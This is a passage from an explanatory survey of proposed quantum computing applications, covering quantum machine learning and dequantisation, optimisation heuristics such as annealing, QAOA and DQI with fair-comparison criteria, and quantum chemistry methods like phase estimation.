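*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (2023) was an ambitious attempt to meet Aaronson's conditions. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The proposal approximates a series of these steps by one large system of linear equations and solves it with HHL. It assumes a heavily pruned network, in which most parameters are zero, so that loading the data and reading out the answer stay fast.

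In *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026) calculated how much computation 100 training steps would take with only 100 non-zero parameters.

| What the comparison includes | Parameters at break-even | Time at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations, against a classical solver | about 1,000 | about 30 years |
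| The same, plus loading and readout | about a million | about 10¹⁹ seconds |
| The whole calculation, against ordinary training | about 10²¹ | more than 10²⁰ seconds |

For comparison, the language model LLaMA has 65 billion parameters, and 10²⁰ seconds is about three trillion years. Readout accounts for most of the increase between the first two rows, because recovering 100 values to within 1 per cent takes about ten billion copies of the output state, and each copy needs a new run.

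The last row is far worse because it compares the quantum method with ordinary training instead of a classical equation solver. The number of operations grows as the cube of the number of parameters for the classical solver, but only in proportion to the number of parameters for ordinary training. The quantum method also needs a classical computer to calculate one gradient before the equations can be set up. Ordinary training calculates 100 gradients over the same 100 steps, so even if the quantum step took no time, the method could be at most about 100 times faster.

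Some of the team's assumptions favour the quantum computer, such as 10-nanosecond gates and a classical computer that performs only a billion operations a second. Against it, the team assumed that nothing runs in parallel and based its estimates on an older HHL-type solver, because nobody had published a fault-tolerant estimate for the better one in the 2023 proposal. A better solver would shorten the times in the table, but it would not raise the limit of 100.

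### Dequantisation

Some exponential speedups disappeared because the data access they assumed helped classical computers just as much. The best-known case is recommendation systems. An online shop has a partial table of customers' product ratings and wants to suggest products. The method assumes that the full table is close to low rank, meaning that a few patterns of taste explain most of it. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) dates the quantum algorithm, by Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash, to March 2016. Its running time grew as the logarithm of the table's size, while the best classical methods at the time took time proportional to the number of customers or products.

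This was a strong candidate for a real exponential speedup because Kerenidis and Prakash specified how to load the data. They stored each customer's ratings in a tree, with the squares of the ratings at the bottom and running totals above. For ratings of 4, 2, 1 and 2, the squares are 16, 4, 1 and 4. The next level holds 20 and 5, and the top holds 25. A quantum computer can work down this tree to prepare a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the ratings.

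*A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) showed that a classical computer can use the same tree to pick products with the same probabilities as measuring the quantum state. The computer starts at the top and goes left with probability 20/25, then left again with probability 16/20, so it reaches the first product 64 per cent of the time. With a million products, the walk takes 20 steps.

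Tang's algorithm uses such walks to pick a small sample of rows and columns, then finds the main patterns of taste in that small table. It samples further to estimate how closely a customer follows each pattern, and then draws a product with the matching odds. The running time again grows only as the logarithm of the table's size.

Researchers call this kind of result dequantisation. They later developed classical algorithms with similar data access for principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which data varies most), low-rank linear equations, and a general framework covering much of quantum linear algebra. Tang proposed that when a quantum algorithm is assumed to load data quickly, a fair comparison should let its classical competitor sample from that data quickly.

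The quantum algorithms could still be faster in practice. The running time of Tang's first dequantised algorithm had such large exponents that Tang called its direct use infeasible. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) measured the remaining gap in the number of times an algorithm has to consult the data. The gap is quartic, so if the quantum algorithm consults the data 100 times, a dequantised one has to consult it roughly 100 million times in the worst case. The AI model GPT-6.1 Sol found the paper's main proof.

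A quartic speedup would pass the break-even test, but the proof of this one omits the time needed to build the quantum computer's memory, which is about one step per entry. In the hardest cases, the classical algorithm can do as well by reading every entry once, which takes about the same number of steps. The quantum computer could therefore be faster overall only if someone used the same stored data many times.

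Dequantisation does not affect HHL on sparse matrices of high rank. Harrow and colleagues proved that a classical algorithm as fast as HHL on every such input could simulate any quantum computer efficiently, which almost no experts think is possible.

### Loading data without storing it

Zhao and colleagues found a way to load ordinary data without a QRAM, using each sample once and then discarding it. Suppose the data are yes-or-no labels for N items, and each sample gives the label of a random item. For each "yes", the computer slightly rotates the phase of that item's amplitude, which changes the amplitude but not the probability of measuring that item. After enough samples, the rotations on each "yes" item add up to a sign flip, and the computer can then use the labels in superposition. The error is inversely proportional to the number of samples.

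The team used this to prove an exponential advantage in memory for linear equations, classification and finding the main component of a data set. The number of qubits grows only as a power of log N, while a classical computer that sees the same number of samples needs nearly N units of memory. The proof does not rely on unproven assumptions about classical algorithms, but it does rely on specially constructed inputs. In simulations on film reviews and on gene activity in single cells, the method used fewer than 60 logical qubits and between 10,000 and a million times less memory than the classical methods tested.

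However, a laptop can easily store a million times 60, or 60 million, numbers, which take up about half a gigabyte. Loading still takes at least about N steps, and the team accepts that a classical computer with enough memory may be faster. A data set too large for a big computing centre might have 10¹⁵ entries, and loading it with one 10-microsecond gate per entry would take about 300 years, although the team expects that much of the loading could run in parallel. The method looks most promising for data that are impractical to store, such as the output of a particle collider, but it would have to process the data as fast as they arrive.

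### Answers that someone can check

Babbush and colleagues propose as a guiding principle that someone must be able to check an application's answer, a standard that random circuit sampling fails. If replacing the answer with an easily produced fake would make a measurable difference to the user, that difference is a way to check the answer. If it would make no difference, the user could have used the fake instead. They allow exceptions, such as certified random numbers.

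The best way to check a quantum computer's answer is with a classical computer. Anyone can confirm the result of Shor's algorithm by multiplying the factors. There may be no such check for the energy of a large molecule, but a second quantum computer can repeat the calculation. Agreement between the two is good evidence that both ran the calculation correctly, but the model of the molecule could still be wrong. Only an experiment can test the model, for example by making a material and measuring it.

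HHL's output is harder to check than a full solution. If you have all of x, you can multiply it by A and see whether you get b. The grid operator has only one number, the heat lost in a district, and would have to check it with a second quantum computer or with measurements on the cables.

### Answers that a classical program can guess

A quantum calculation can be complicated and checkable and still give an answer that needs no quantum computer. For example, if 50 qubits are in a random quantum state, the probability that the first one reads 1 is 0.5, with a typical deviation of about 0.000000015. A classical program that always prints 0.5 is right to seven decimal places, and a quantum computer would need about 10¹⁵ runs to detect the difference. The entanglement that makes a state hard to simulate also tends to push its measurable properties towards an average that doesn't depend on the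 input, an effect known as concentration.

The proof that HHL solves a problem that is hard for classical computers covers only the worst inputs. Babbush and colleagues write that typical inputs, such as random sparse matrices, are often easy for these computers because the quantities of interest concentrate, meaning they fall close to predictable values. An application therefore needs a type of input for which the answer varies noticeably in ways that no classical shortcut can predict.

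The requirement is hard to meet, as a November 2026 result shows. *Classical algorithms for sparse random Hamiltonians via free probability* (Ding, King and Schuster, 2026) studies a model of a chaotic quantum system that other researchers had proposed as a candidate for quantum advantage. The model's properties differ from one random example to the next by amounts that a quantum computer can easily measure, so guessing the average is not enough. The paper's classical algorithm starts with the average and adds a short series of corrections, calculated from the system's short-time behaviour. It predicts long-time and low-temperature behaviour in almost the same time as a quantum simulation, and even a phase transition does not slow it down.

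The model is easier to analyse than a natural system because each interaction acts on a random selection of the qubits, typically about three-quarters of them, however far apart they are. The same shortcut may therefore not exist for simulations of real materials. The result still shows that large differences between examples are weak evidence that a problem is hard for classical computers.

### HHL after 4,000 citations

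Babbush and colleagues report that the original HHL paper has more than 4,000 citations, but that they know of no paper identifying a promising real-world use with a super-quadratic speedup. They also know of no family of typical inputs that is hard for classical computers. Finding one would be enough for Stage II.

Work since then has improved the theory but has not identified a use. The October 2026 list by Kammerlander and colleagues still places linear equations at Stage I. It includes possible areas, such as differential equations and the physics of many interacting particles, but no specific case. *Quantum Complexity of Solving Linear Equations on Higher-Order Networks* (2026) extends the proof of worst-case hardness to equations on a kind of generalised network, with the caveat that practical advantage still depends on the input, the problem instances and the information extracted.

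Someone may still find an application. The most plausible ones use inputs that a short formula or another quantum calculation can generate, which avoids the loading problem. Customer records and sensor readings can rarely be generated this way.

### The strongest learning results

Two kinds of machine learning avoid these difficulties better than HHL does. One is generative modelling, in which a computer learns from examples and then produces new ones. In *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025) trained a quantum model to learn how random output bit strings depend on an input string. They designed it so that training runs on a classical computer and avoids barren plateaus, flat regions where training stalls. The model's settings can be learned from examples whose inputs make it easy to analyse, but for other inputs its outputs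 are hard to produce without a quantum computer.

On a Google chip with up to 68 qubits, the trained quantum model outperformed transformers (the type of neural network behind chatbots) and decision trees given the same data at larger sizes. The test favoured the quantum model, because the team generated the data from a quantum circuit of the same form. Classical computers could still simulate the largest experiment. For problems beyond that range, the team relied on a mathematical mapping to earlier data from random circuit sampling. No one has found a real data set with this kind of pattern, and Huang and colleagues describe the remaining steps to a useful advantage as an open question.

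They also trained a 40-qubit system to find a short quantum circuit that does the same job as a long simulation of a physical system. They proved that no efficient classical method can do this in general, unless classical computers can efficiently do everything quantum computers can. They had built the system in the experiment to have such a circuit. The method would be useful if undiscovered short circuits also exist for physical systems that people want to simulate.

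The most firmly established advantage is in learning from data that is already quantum. Suppose an experiment produces many copies of an unknown quantum state, and you want to predict the results of many different measurements on it. Some of these measurements are incompatible, so making one measurement on a copy destroys information needed for others. A quantum computer can store two copies and measure them together, which gives information about the size of all the expected results at once. For certain tasks, the number of copies needed then grows in proportion to the number of qubits, while measuring one copy at a time requires exponentially many.

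Huang and colleagues write that researchers have proved exponential advantages of this kind and demonstrated them in experiments. To use them, a laboratory would have to pass quantum states directly from its instruments to the computer's memory, for example by connecting a quantum sensor to the qubits. These advantages don't apply to text, images or customer records, which are ordinary data.

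## Optimisation: comparing methods that come without guarantees

Optimisation mostly avoids the data-loading problem, because a few thousand numbers can describe a scheduling problem that no computer can solve exactly. Grover's search applies to almost any optimisation problem, but its quadratic speedup is usually too small for a quantum computer to overtake a classical one in a reasonable time. The quantum methods that might do better are mostly heuristics, which often work well but carry no guarantee. They compete with classical heuristics that specialists have improved for decades, so most claims of a quantum advantage depend on how fair the comparison was.

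### From a schedule to a cost function

Suppose a telephone company has 60 repair jobs and two technicians. Some pairs of jobs overlap in time, and the company wants as few overlapping pairs as possible to go to the same technician. Let xᵢ be 0 if the first technician takes job i and 1 if the second does. For an overlapping pair i and j, the expression 1 − xᵢ − xⱼ + 2xᵢxⱼ equals 1 if both jobs go to the same technician and 0 if they don't. Adding up these expressions for all overlapping pairs gives a cost function that counts the clashes. If three jobs all overlap with one another, at least two of them must go to the same technician, so the lowest possible cost for those three is 1. There are about a billion billion ways to assign the 60 jobs.

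Mathematicians call this problem MaxCut. They draw a point for each job and a line for each overlapping pair, then look for the split into two groups that puts the most lines between the groups. With k technicians, the problem becomes Max-k-Cut.

Business rules enter the cost function as penalties. In portfolio selection, xᵢ = 1 means buying asset i, and the cost is the portfolio's risk minus its expected return. If the manager wants exactly 20 assets, the cost function also includes a large number times (x₁ + x₂ + … − 20)², which is zero only when the portfolio has 20 assets. A delivery company can use the same method to make sure exactly one van takes each parcel. Minimising a cost function that multiplies at most two yes-or-no variables together and handles all rules by penalties is a QUBO (quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation) problem. Quantum annealers take problems in this form.

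Rewriting a problem as a set of yes-or-no choices can make it harder. If an investor can hold any fraction of each asset, ordinary software finds the exact minimum-risk portfolio for thousands of assets. Portfolio selection becomes difficult only when it involves yes-or-no choices, such as whether to hold each asset when the number of holdings is limited. Even then, the exact optimum is little more useful than a good approximation, because the expected returns are rough estimates.

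### Annealing, QAOA and DQI

The company D-Wave uses **quantum annealing**. The operator sets the strength of the connections between qubits so that patterns of 0s and 1s representing better solutions have lower energy. A strong field first holds every qubit in an equal mixture of 0 and 1. The machine then weakens the field while strengthening the connections. If this happens slowly enough and nothing disturbs the qubits, they stay in their lowest-energy state and end up representing the best solution. The smaller the gap between the lowest energy and the next one, the longer this takes, and the gap can shrink exponentially as hard problems grow. In practice, operators run many short anneals and keep the best answer. Each qubit also connects directly to only a limited number of others, so one variable may take up a chain of qubits.

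**The quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA)** runs on gate-based quantum computers and alternates two operations. The phaser rotates the phase of each assignment's amplitude by an angle proportional to its cost, and the mixer moves amplitude between assignments that differ in one bit. For two overlapping jobs, the four assignments 00, 01, 10 and 11 each start with an amplitude of 1/2. The phaser turns the phase of 01 and 10, where the jobs don't clash, by a quarter turn relative to the others. With the right amount of mixing, the contributions to 00 and 11 then cancel, and a measurement always gives 01 or 10. Larger problems need many rounds, and the number of rounds is called the depth, p. Two angles must be chosen for each round.

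**Decoded quantum interferometry (DQI)** is newer. Jordan, Shutty and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry*, introduced it for problems that ask for as many satisfied constraints as possible. Suppose each constraint is an equation stating whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even. A candidate's score is the number of equations it satisfies minus the number it doesn't. DQI prepares a state in which each candidate's amplitude is a polynomial of its score. If the amplitude is simply proportional to the score, a candidate with a score of 20 is four times as likely to appear as one with a score of 10. (So is a candidate with a score of −20, but a better choice of polynomial avoids this.)

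When each candidate's amplitude is proportional to its score, applying a Hadamard gate to every qubit converts between the exponentially long list of amplitudes and a short list with one entry per equation. The computer can therefore prepare the short list and apply the gates to get the long one, without calculating each candidate's score. Favouring good candidates more strongly requires amplitudes given by a higher-degree polynomial in the score, and the short list then covers combinations of several equations. For the amplitudes to interfere, the computer has to erase its record of which equations it combined, which requires identifying them from their combined effect alone. This is the same task as working out which bits flipped in a damaged message, so DQI can use existing decoders for error-correcting codes.

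The quality of DQI's answer depends on how many errors the decoder can correct. If half of all possible values satisfy each constraint, and the decoder can correct errors in a fraction e of the positions, DQI satisfies an expected fraction 1/2 + √(e(1 − e)) of the constraints. Correcting errors in 5 per cent of the positions gives 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

### Rules for a fair comparison

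Kammerlander and colleagues include a quantum heuristic in their list only if researchers can compare it with a classical one on matching terms. A fair comparison needs four things:

1. **The same instances.** Both methods solve the same problems, which should resemble the ones that people need solved.
2. **The same solution quality.** A heuristic usually finds better answers if it runs longer, so the fair measure is how long each method takes to reach a given quality.
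3. **A well-tuned competitor.** This means a leading commercial solver or a specialised heuristic, set up with as much care as the quantum method.
4. **The total time and cost.** Quantum Pirates' *IBM Quantum advantage, Claude cracks HAWK PQC, AT&T and D-Wave, ZuriQ, Multiverse*, an August 2026 newsletter, lists items that companies should count, including queueing, calibration, repeated and discarded runs, specialist labour and checking the answer.

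Commercial solvers also have the advantage that they often report a bound on how far their answer can be from the best one. Quantum heuristics give no such bound, but researchers can still measure the gap on test problems built to have a known best answer, as in *Comparing classical and quantum QUBO solvers* (2026).

Jordan and colleagues' own tests show how much the third rule matters. The team designed a problem to suit DQI, with 31,216 variables and 50,000 odd-or-even equations, and tried several classical methods on it.

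| Method | Running time | Equations satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| DQI | 8 seconds for the decoding step | at least 83.1% |
| Simulated annealing | 8 seconds on one core | 76.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 73 hours on five cores | 83.2% |
| Heuristic written for these instances | 7 minutes on one core | 88.0% |

DQI looks about 100,000 times faster than simulated annealing. But the team then wrote a variant of simulated annealing that weights equations by how many variables they contain, and it took seven minutes to find a better solution than DQI's. The 8 seconds for DQI is also the time a classical computer took to run the decoder, because no quantum computer could run the whole algorithm. A slow fault-tolerant quantum computer would take longer.

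### D-Wave at AT&T

D-Wave has paying customers for optimisation, and its deployments are the closest thing to commercial use on the list of applications. Quantum Pirates reported that the telecoms company AT&T had signed a new agreement to use D-Wave's annealers more widely in its network operations. The planned uses include outage detection, technician routing, network planning and traffic management. D-Wave's best-known claim of quantum advantage, however, concerns a physics problem, the simulation of magnetic materials.

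Unlike most quantum demonstrations, AT&T's work addresses real problems. But the newsletter's account gives no running times, savings or comparison with another solver, so it can't support a claim of quantum advantage. A renewed contract is some evidence that the service is useful, but much weaker evidence that the quantum part makes it useful, because D-Wave also sells hybrid solvers, which send only parts of the problem to the annealer.

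AT&T could run a fair test cheaply by giving D-Wave's solver and a leading commercial solver the same month of real technician schedules, the same time limit and the same rules about shifts and skills. It could also replace the annealer in the hybrid solver with a classical heuristic and see whether the routes get worse. As in the Telstra case, a saving over the company's previous method would not show whether the annealer helps.

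### QAOA on random 8-SAT

The most detailed case for QAOA concerns a satisfiability problem called 8-SAT. The task is to find values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy every condition, or clause, in a list. Each clause gives a value for each of eight variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has the value given. *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (Omanakuttan, He and colleagues at JPMorganChase, 2025) studies random instances with 176 clauses per variable. At this density, solutions are rare and the instances are close to their hardest. With 179 variables, there are 31,504 clauses and on average about two solutions among some 10⁵⁴ assignments.

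The estimate relies on Boulebnane and Montanaro's earlier finding that depth-p QAOA solves a problem with n variables with a probability of about 2^(−0.69 × p^(−0.32) × n). With 179 variables and a depth of 623, that is about one in 55,000. Amplitude amplification, the general form of Grover's method, raises this to near certainty in about 185 rounds. The team allowed four times as long because nobody knows the exact success probability in advance. Greater depth gives a larger speedup over Sparrow, the best classical solver the team tested.

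| Speedup over Sparrow | Depth | Variables at break-even | Physical qubits | Time at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 71 | 242 | 152 million | 3 years |
| Cubic | 253 | 191 | 84 million | 65 hours |
| Quartic | 623 | 179 | 74 million | 15 hours |

The variables need only 179 logical qubits. But the machine works on many clauses at once, each of which needs extra qubits for about 40 steps, so the total is nearly 30,000 logical qubits.

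This comparison follows some of the rules well. Both methods solve the same instances, and a solution either satisfies every clause or doesn't, so its quality is not in dispute. The team also chose a strong classical competitor, Sparrow, whose running time grows as only 2^(0.176n), or about 1.13ⁿ. Earlier studies assumed that classical running time grows as 2^(0.345n) or 2^(0.42n). Kammerlander and colleagues cite a depth-14 QAOA result of 1.23ⁿ that beats a classical 1.25ⁿ, but the same QAOA is slower than Sparrow unless it also uses amplitude amplification, which brings it to 1.11ⁿ.

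The main weakness is how little classical hardware the comparison uses. The 15-hour result compares 74 million physical qubits with 46 processor cores, fewer than one modern server chip has. The team chose 46 because that many cores use about 270 watts, the same as the electronics that decode the quantum computer's error checks. That leaves out the power for the rest of the quantum computer.

The team also compared QAOA with Sparrow running on all 725,760 cores of the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer. With existing techniques, the break-even point moved to 203 variables and 65 hours. But this assumes that Sparrow gains little from so many cores. By the team's formula, a single core would take about 15 months on this problem, so the whole supercomputer is less than 200 times faster. If Sparrow could use all the cores fully, the two would break even at 296 variables, after three weeks and with 154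 million qubits. Sparrow is a random search that can start afresh on every core, so the true break-even point may be closer to 296 variables.

The team's most optimistic estimate is 2.94 hours with 8.88 million qubits. It assumes the same limit on Sparrow, error rates ten times lower, error-correction cycles five times faster and a fivefold saving on the most resource-intensive gates.

The evidence for the formula also comes from small depths, and the team acknowledges that the pattern may not hold at a depth of 623. *Comparing classical and quantum QUBO solvers* used a different family of problems to test the more optimistic idea that the success probability stays constant if depth grows in proportion to size. The probability fell at every depth tested, including twice the number of variables. This is consistent with the formula, which also predicts a fall, but it shows that adding rounds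 in proportion to size may not be enough. The range of sizes was too narrow to settle what happens on larger problems. The estimate also ignores the overhead of moving qubits around the machine, which could be large with so many operations running at once.

Solving random 8-SAT has no known practical use. Satisfiability solvers are useful for checking hardware and software designs, but Kammerlander and colleagues note that industrial instances have a lot of structure that specialised classical heuristics exploit. Omanakuttan and colleagues have not tested whether their speedup extends to such problems, and leave that to future work.

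Experiments are still tiny by comparison. Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran QAOA on 12 logical qubits with 2,132 physical two-qubit gates, according to Quantum.world. Twelve qubits can represent at most 4,096 assignments, which a laptop can check in a fraction of a second. The experiment is a useful test of error correction on a real algorithm, but it provides no evidence about whether QAOA beats classical heuristics.

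### DQI and a problem nobody asked for

The case for DQI is much stronger on a problem called optimal polynomial intersection (OPI), a kind of curve fitting over a finite field, which is a number system with a fixed number of elements. Each of many points has a list of allowed values, and the task is to find a polynomial of limited degree that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible. DQI turns this into the problem of decoding Reed–Solomon codes, which have fast and powerful decoders.

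Jordan and colleagues considered polynomials with one coefficient for every ten points, where about half of all values are allowed at each point. DQI finds a polynomial that takes an allowed value at 72 per cent of the points. The best fast classical method they found, Prange's algorithm, reaches 55 per cent. It picks as many points as there are coefficients, chooses an allowed value at each, and computes the polynomial through them. At the remaining points, the polynomial takes an allowed value only by chance, about half the time.

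*Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025) estimates the computing resources needed for an instance with 4,095 points and 70 coefficients of 12 bits each. Prange's algorithm would typically satisfy about 2,050 constraints, and the target for DQI is 2,393. The best known classical attack would need about 2 × 10²³ attempts to reach that target by chance. A million cores, each making a million attempts a second, would take about 6,000 years. Anyone can check the answer by counting the points where the polynomial takes an allowed value.

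For this instance, DQI needs 1,885 logical qubits, or about 800,000 physical ones, and 5.7 million Toffoli gates per run. The original paper estimated about an hour in total. A November 2026 revision raised this to six hours, because a run at this size usually falls short of 2,393. The team now expects to need about 22 runs of 16 minutes each, of which about 17 would be error-free. Each run still needs only about a thousandth as many gates as breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key.

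The classical responses to DQI have been much more successful on other problems than on OPI:

- **MaxCut.** *No Quantum Advantage in Decoded Quantum Interferometry for MaxCut* (2025) showed that a classical computer can efficiently find the exact best answer to every MaxCut instance for which DQI then had a useful guarantee.
- **Max-k-Cut.** Apte, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle Codes and Decoded Quantum Interferometry*, improved the guarantees for MaxCut and Max-k-Cut and still ruled out a quantum advantage in the cases they analysed. If every job overlaps with 100 others, their formulas give about 50.5 per cent of overlapping pairs separated for DQI and about 56 per cent for a classical algorithm.
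- **Random problems without structure.** *Spin Glass Transitions Obstruct Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2025) identified a barrier to DQI on these. Kammerlander and colleagues report a conjecture that classical algorithms can match or beat DQI on such problems as long as it uses a classical decoder.
- **OPI.** An improved version of Prange's algorithm cut the number of attempts for the 4,095-point instance by a factor of about 2,400, and for some smaller instances by more than a million. The number still grows exponentially. *Worst-Case Quantum Algorithm for Optimal Polynomial Intersection Beyond Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026), from July, still treats Prange's algorithm as the best known classical heuristic.

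There is no proof that OPI is hard for classical computers. Kramer, Gil-Fuster and Schreiber (2026), in *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry*, proved something close to this for a variant of the problem. In one example, DQI scores about 0.85, and no efficient classical algorithm can reliably do better than 0.65. But the proof assumes that an algorithm can learn about the allowed values only by asking whether a particular value is allowed. In a real instance, the lists of allowed values have a description that an algorithm might exploit. Khattar and colleagues point out that none of the known classical attacks uses the low degree of the polynomial, and they see no fundamental reason why a future one couldn't.

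OPI's bigger weakness is that it has no known use. Khattar and colleagues themselves call it "essentially a contrived problem". Kammerlander and colleagues mention related problems in coding theory and cryptography, but Jordan and colleagues found that the classical methods for those problems don't work for the sizes and proportions where DQI does well. This suggests that the useful versions are different problems from the ones where DQI does well.

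Babbush and colleagues argue that starting from an industrial problem and trying to invent a quantum algorithm for it is "rarely fruitful", and that researchers should start from a proven quantum method and look for problems that fit. DQI on OPI is the best test of this advice in optimisation. It has a large speedup, checkable answers and moderate resource requirements, and the only thing missing is an industrial problem that fits it. Schedules and delivery routes don't resemble polynomials over a finite field. MaxCut does resemble a scheduling problem, but classical algorithms beat DQI on it.

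### What two proofs from October 2026 change

On October 6, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The proof implies limits on approximation algorithms, which guarantee an answer within a certain percentage of the best one. For MaxCut, a classical algorithm from the 1990s guarantees an average of at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number of separated pairs. The proof implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Researchers don't expect quantum computers to solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

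This removes one place where a quantum advantage might have been possible. *No Quantum Advantage in Decoded Quantum Interferometry for MaxCut* suggested looking for problems with a gap between what classical algorithms can guarantee and what is known to be NP-hard. For MaxCut, that gap ran from 87.8 to 94.1 per cent, and it has now closed. Many other optimisation problems have similar limits. However, these limits apply to guarantees covering every instance, so a quantum computer could still do better on the particular instances a company has, or find equally good answers sooner.

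The other result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time to solve 3-SAT (satisfiability with three variables per clause) must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, described the refutation by OpenAI's AI in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. The algorithms are classical, and standard conversions extend the result to 8-SAT.

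A classical algorithm with a subexponential running time undermines claims about how quantum algorithms scale. At depth 623, QAOA with amplitude amplification takes time proportional to about 2^(0.044n) on random 8-SAT, a quartic speedup over Sparrow. But the subexponential algorithm must eventually overtake QAOA at this depth, so QAOA no longer has a speedup over the best classical method. QAOA could keep up only if its depth grew with n. If Boulebnane and Montanaro's formula held at every depth, a depth of n would also give a subexponential running time, but nobody has shown that the formula holds that generally.

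At practical sizes, the new algorithm almost certainly makes no difference. The standard way to turn an eight-variable clause into three-variable clauses adds five new variables, so the 179-variable instance becomes a 3-SAT problem with about 158,000 variables. Even on the generous assumption that the new algorithm needs only 2^√n steps, it would take about 2³⁹⁷ steps, while Sparrow finds a solution in 15 hours on 46 cores. Someone may find a faster version that works on 8-SAT directly, but for now the 15-hour estimate depends on Sparrow's performance and the assumptions about QAOA.

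The refutation doesn't directly undermine DQI's speedup on OPI either. The 4,095-point instance has only 840 unknown bits, but each constraint can depend on all of them. Converting it to a 3-SAT problem would therefore add so many variables that the new algorithm would offer no obvious gain over Prange's.

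## Chemistry: whether ordinary computers already do the job

Chemistry avoids most of the problems that rule out other applications. Molecules obey quantum mechanics, so their electrons map naturally onto qubits. A few million numbers describe even a hard case, the answer can be a single energy, and drug and catalyst companies already pay for such energies. But chemists have spent decades improving programs that calculate the same energies on ordinary computers. A quantum computer is worth building for chemistry only if those programs fail on some molecules, and they may have succeeded on the most famous example in January 2026.

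### Orbitals, configurations and strong correlation

The standard task is to fix the positions of the atomic nuclei and find the lowest energy the electrons can have, called the ground-state energy. Chemists mostly want differences between such energies, such as the energy barrier that a reaction has to cross, which sets its speed. The speed depends exponentially on the barrier, so at room temperature an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) changes the predicted speed about fivefold. Chemists therefore aim for errors of at most 1 kcal/mol, which they call chemical accuracy. In the units most programs use, this is 1.6 millihartree (mHa).

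A program describes the electrons with a limited set of orbitals. Each orbital is a region around the nuclei that can hold two electrons, one with spin up and one with spin down. A configuration is one way of placing the electrons in the orbitals, and a quantum state has an amplitude for every configuration. A quantum computer needs one qubit for each spin in each orbital, so 76 orbitals take 152 qubits. A classical computer can't store the full state, because 113 electrons in 76 orbitals have about 4 × 10³⁵ possible configurations.

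For most molecules this doesn't matter, because one configuration has most of the weight. The coupled cluster method starts from that configuration and adds corrections for moving one, two or more electrons to other orbitals. The CCSD(T) version, which treats moves of three electrons approximately, is the usual standard of accuracy. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points to versions that handle thousands of electrons on a few processor cores.

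The hard cases are strongly correlated, meaning several configurations matter about equally. A stretched hydrogen molecule is the simplest example. Its two electrons normally share an orbital that spreads over both atoms. If you pull the atoms far apart, this configuration still puts both electrons on the same atom half the time, when each atom should have one. Adding a second configuration with the opposite sign cancels this error. Metal atoms with many unpaired electrons cause the same problem on a much larger scale.

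Chemists confine the difficult part of the calculation to an active space, the orbitals whose occupation is uncertain, and approximate the effect of the others. *Utility-scale quantum computational chemistry* (Castaldo and Reiher, 2026) sorts molecules by the active space they need. Established classical methods handle most molecules, which need a small active space or none. A minority need a large share of the outer orbitals and are very hard for classical computers. These include enzymes with clusters of several metal atoms, and probably many of the rough surfaces on which industrial catalysts work.

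The main classical method for these molecules is the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a tensor network method. It arranges the orbitals in a line and stores a limited amount of information about how each part of the line depends on the rest. A number called the bond dimension sets this limit. Raising it improves accuracy, but doubling it makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

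### Phase estimation

The standard quantum method for finding an energy is phase estimation. A state with a definite energy changes over time in only one way: its amplitudes all rotate in phase together, at a rate proportional to the energy. Phase estimation measures that rate in five steps:

1. Prepare a starting state on the qubits that represent the orbitals. This is usually an approximate ground state from a classical calculation.
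2. Apply a Hadamard gate to each of M extra qubits, so that each has equal amplitudes for 0 and 1.
3. Simulate the electrons for one short time step if the first extra qubit is 1, for two steps if the second is 1, for four steps if the third is 1, and so on. Each extra qubit's amplitude for 1 picks up the rotation from its own simulation.
4. Apply the inverse quantum Fourier transform, a short circuit that uses interference to turn these rotations into binary digits.
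5. Measure the extra qubits and convert the digits into an energy.

Suppose one time step rotates the phase by five-eighths of a turn. Two steps rotate it by one and a quarter turns, which looks like a quarter turn. Four steps rotate it by two and a half turns, which looks like half a turn. The inverse Fourier transform converts these three rotations into the binary digits 101, or 5, so the phase is five-eighths of a turn. Each extra digit halves the error but doubles the number of time steps, and therefore the running time, as in amplitude estimation.

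The starting state matters because it is usually a mixture of the ground state and states with higher energies. Each run measures the energy of one of these states, chosen at random. The chance of getting the ground state is its weight in the mixture, which is the square of a quantity called the overlap. If the weight is 20 per cent, 14 runs have about a 96 per cent chance of finding the ground state at least once, and the user keeps the lowest energy. Lee and colleagues found that the best single configuration for the FeMo-cofactor, an enzyme cluster, had a weight of only about one in ten million. At nine hours per run, finding the ground state from that configuration would take about 10,000 years.

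### What noisy machines can do

Phase estimation on a molecule of interest needs hundreds of millions of gates, far too many for a noisy machine. In 2014 Alberto Peruzzo, Jarrod McClean and colleagues proposed an alternative, the variational quantum eigensolver (VQE). A short circuit with adjustable settings prepares a trial state, the quantum computer measures its energy, and a classical computer adjusts the settings to lower it. No trial state can have less energy than the true ground state, so a lower energy is always closer to the true value. For several years VQE was the main hope for useful chemistry without error correction.

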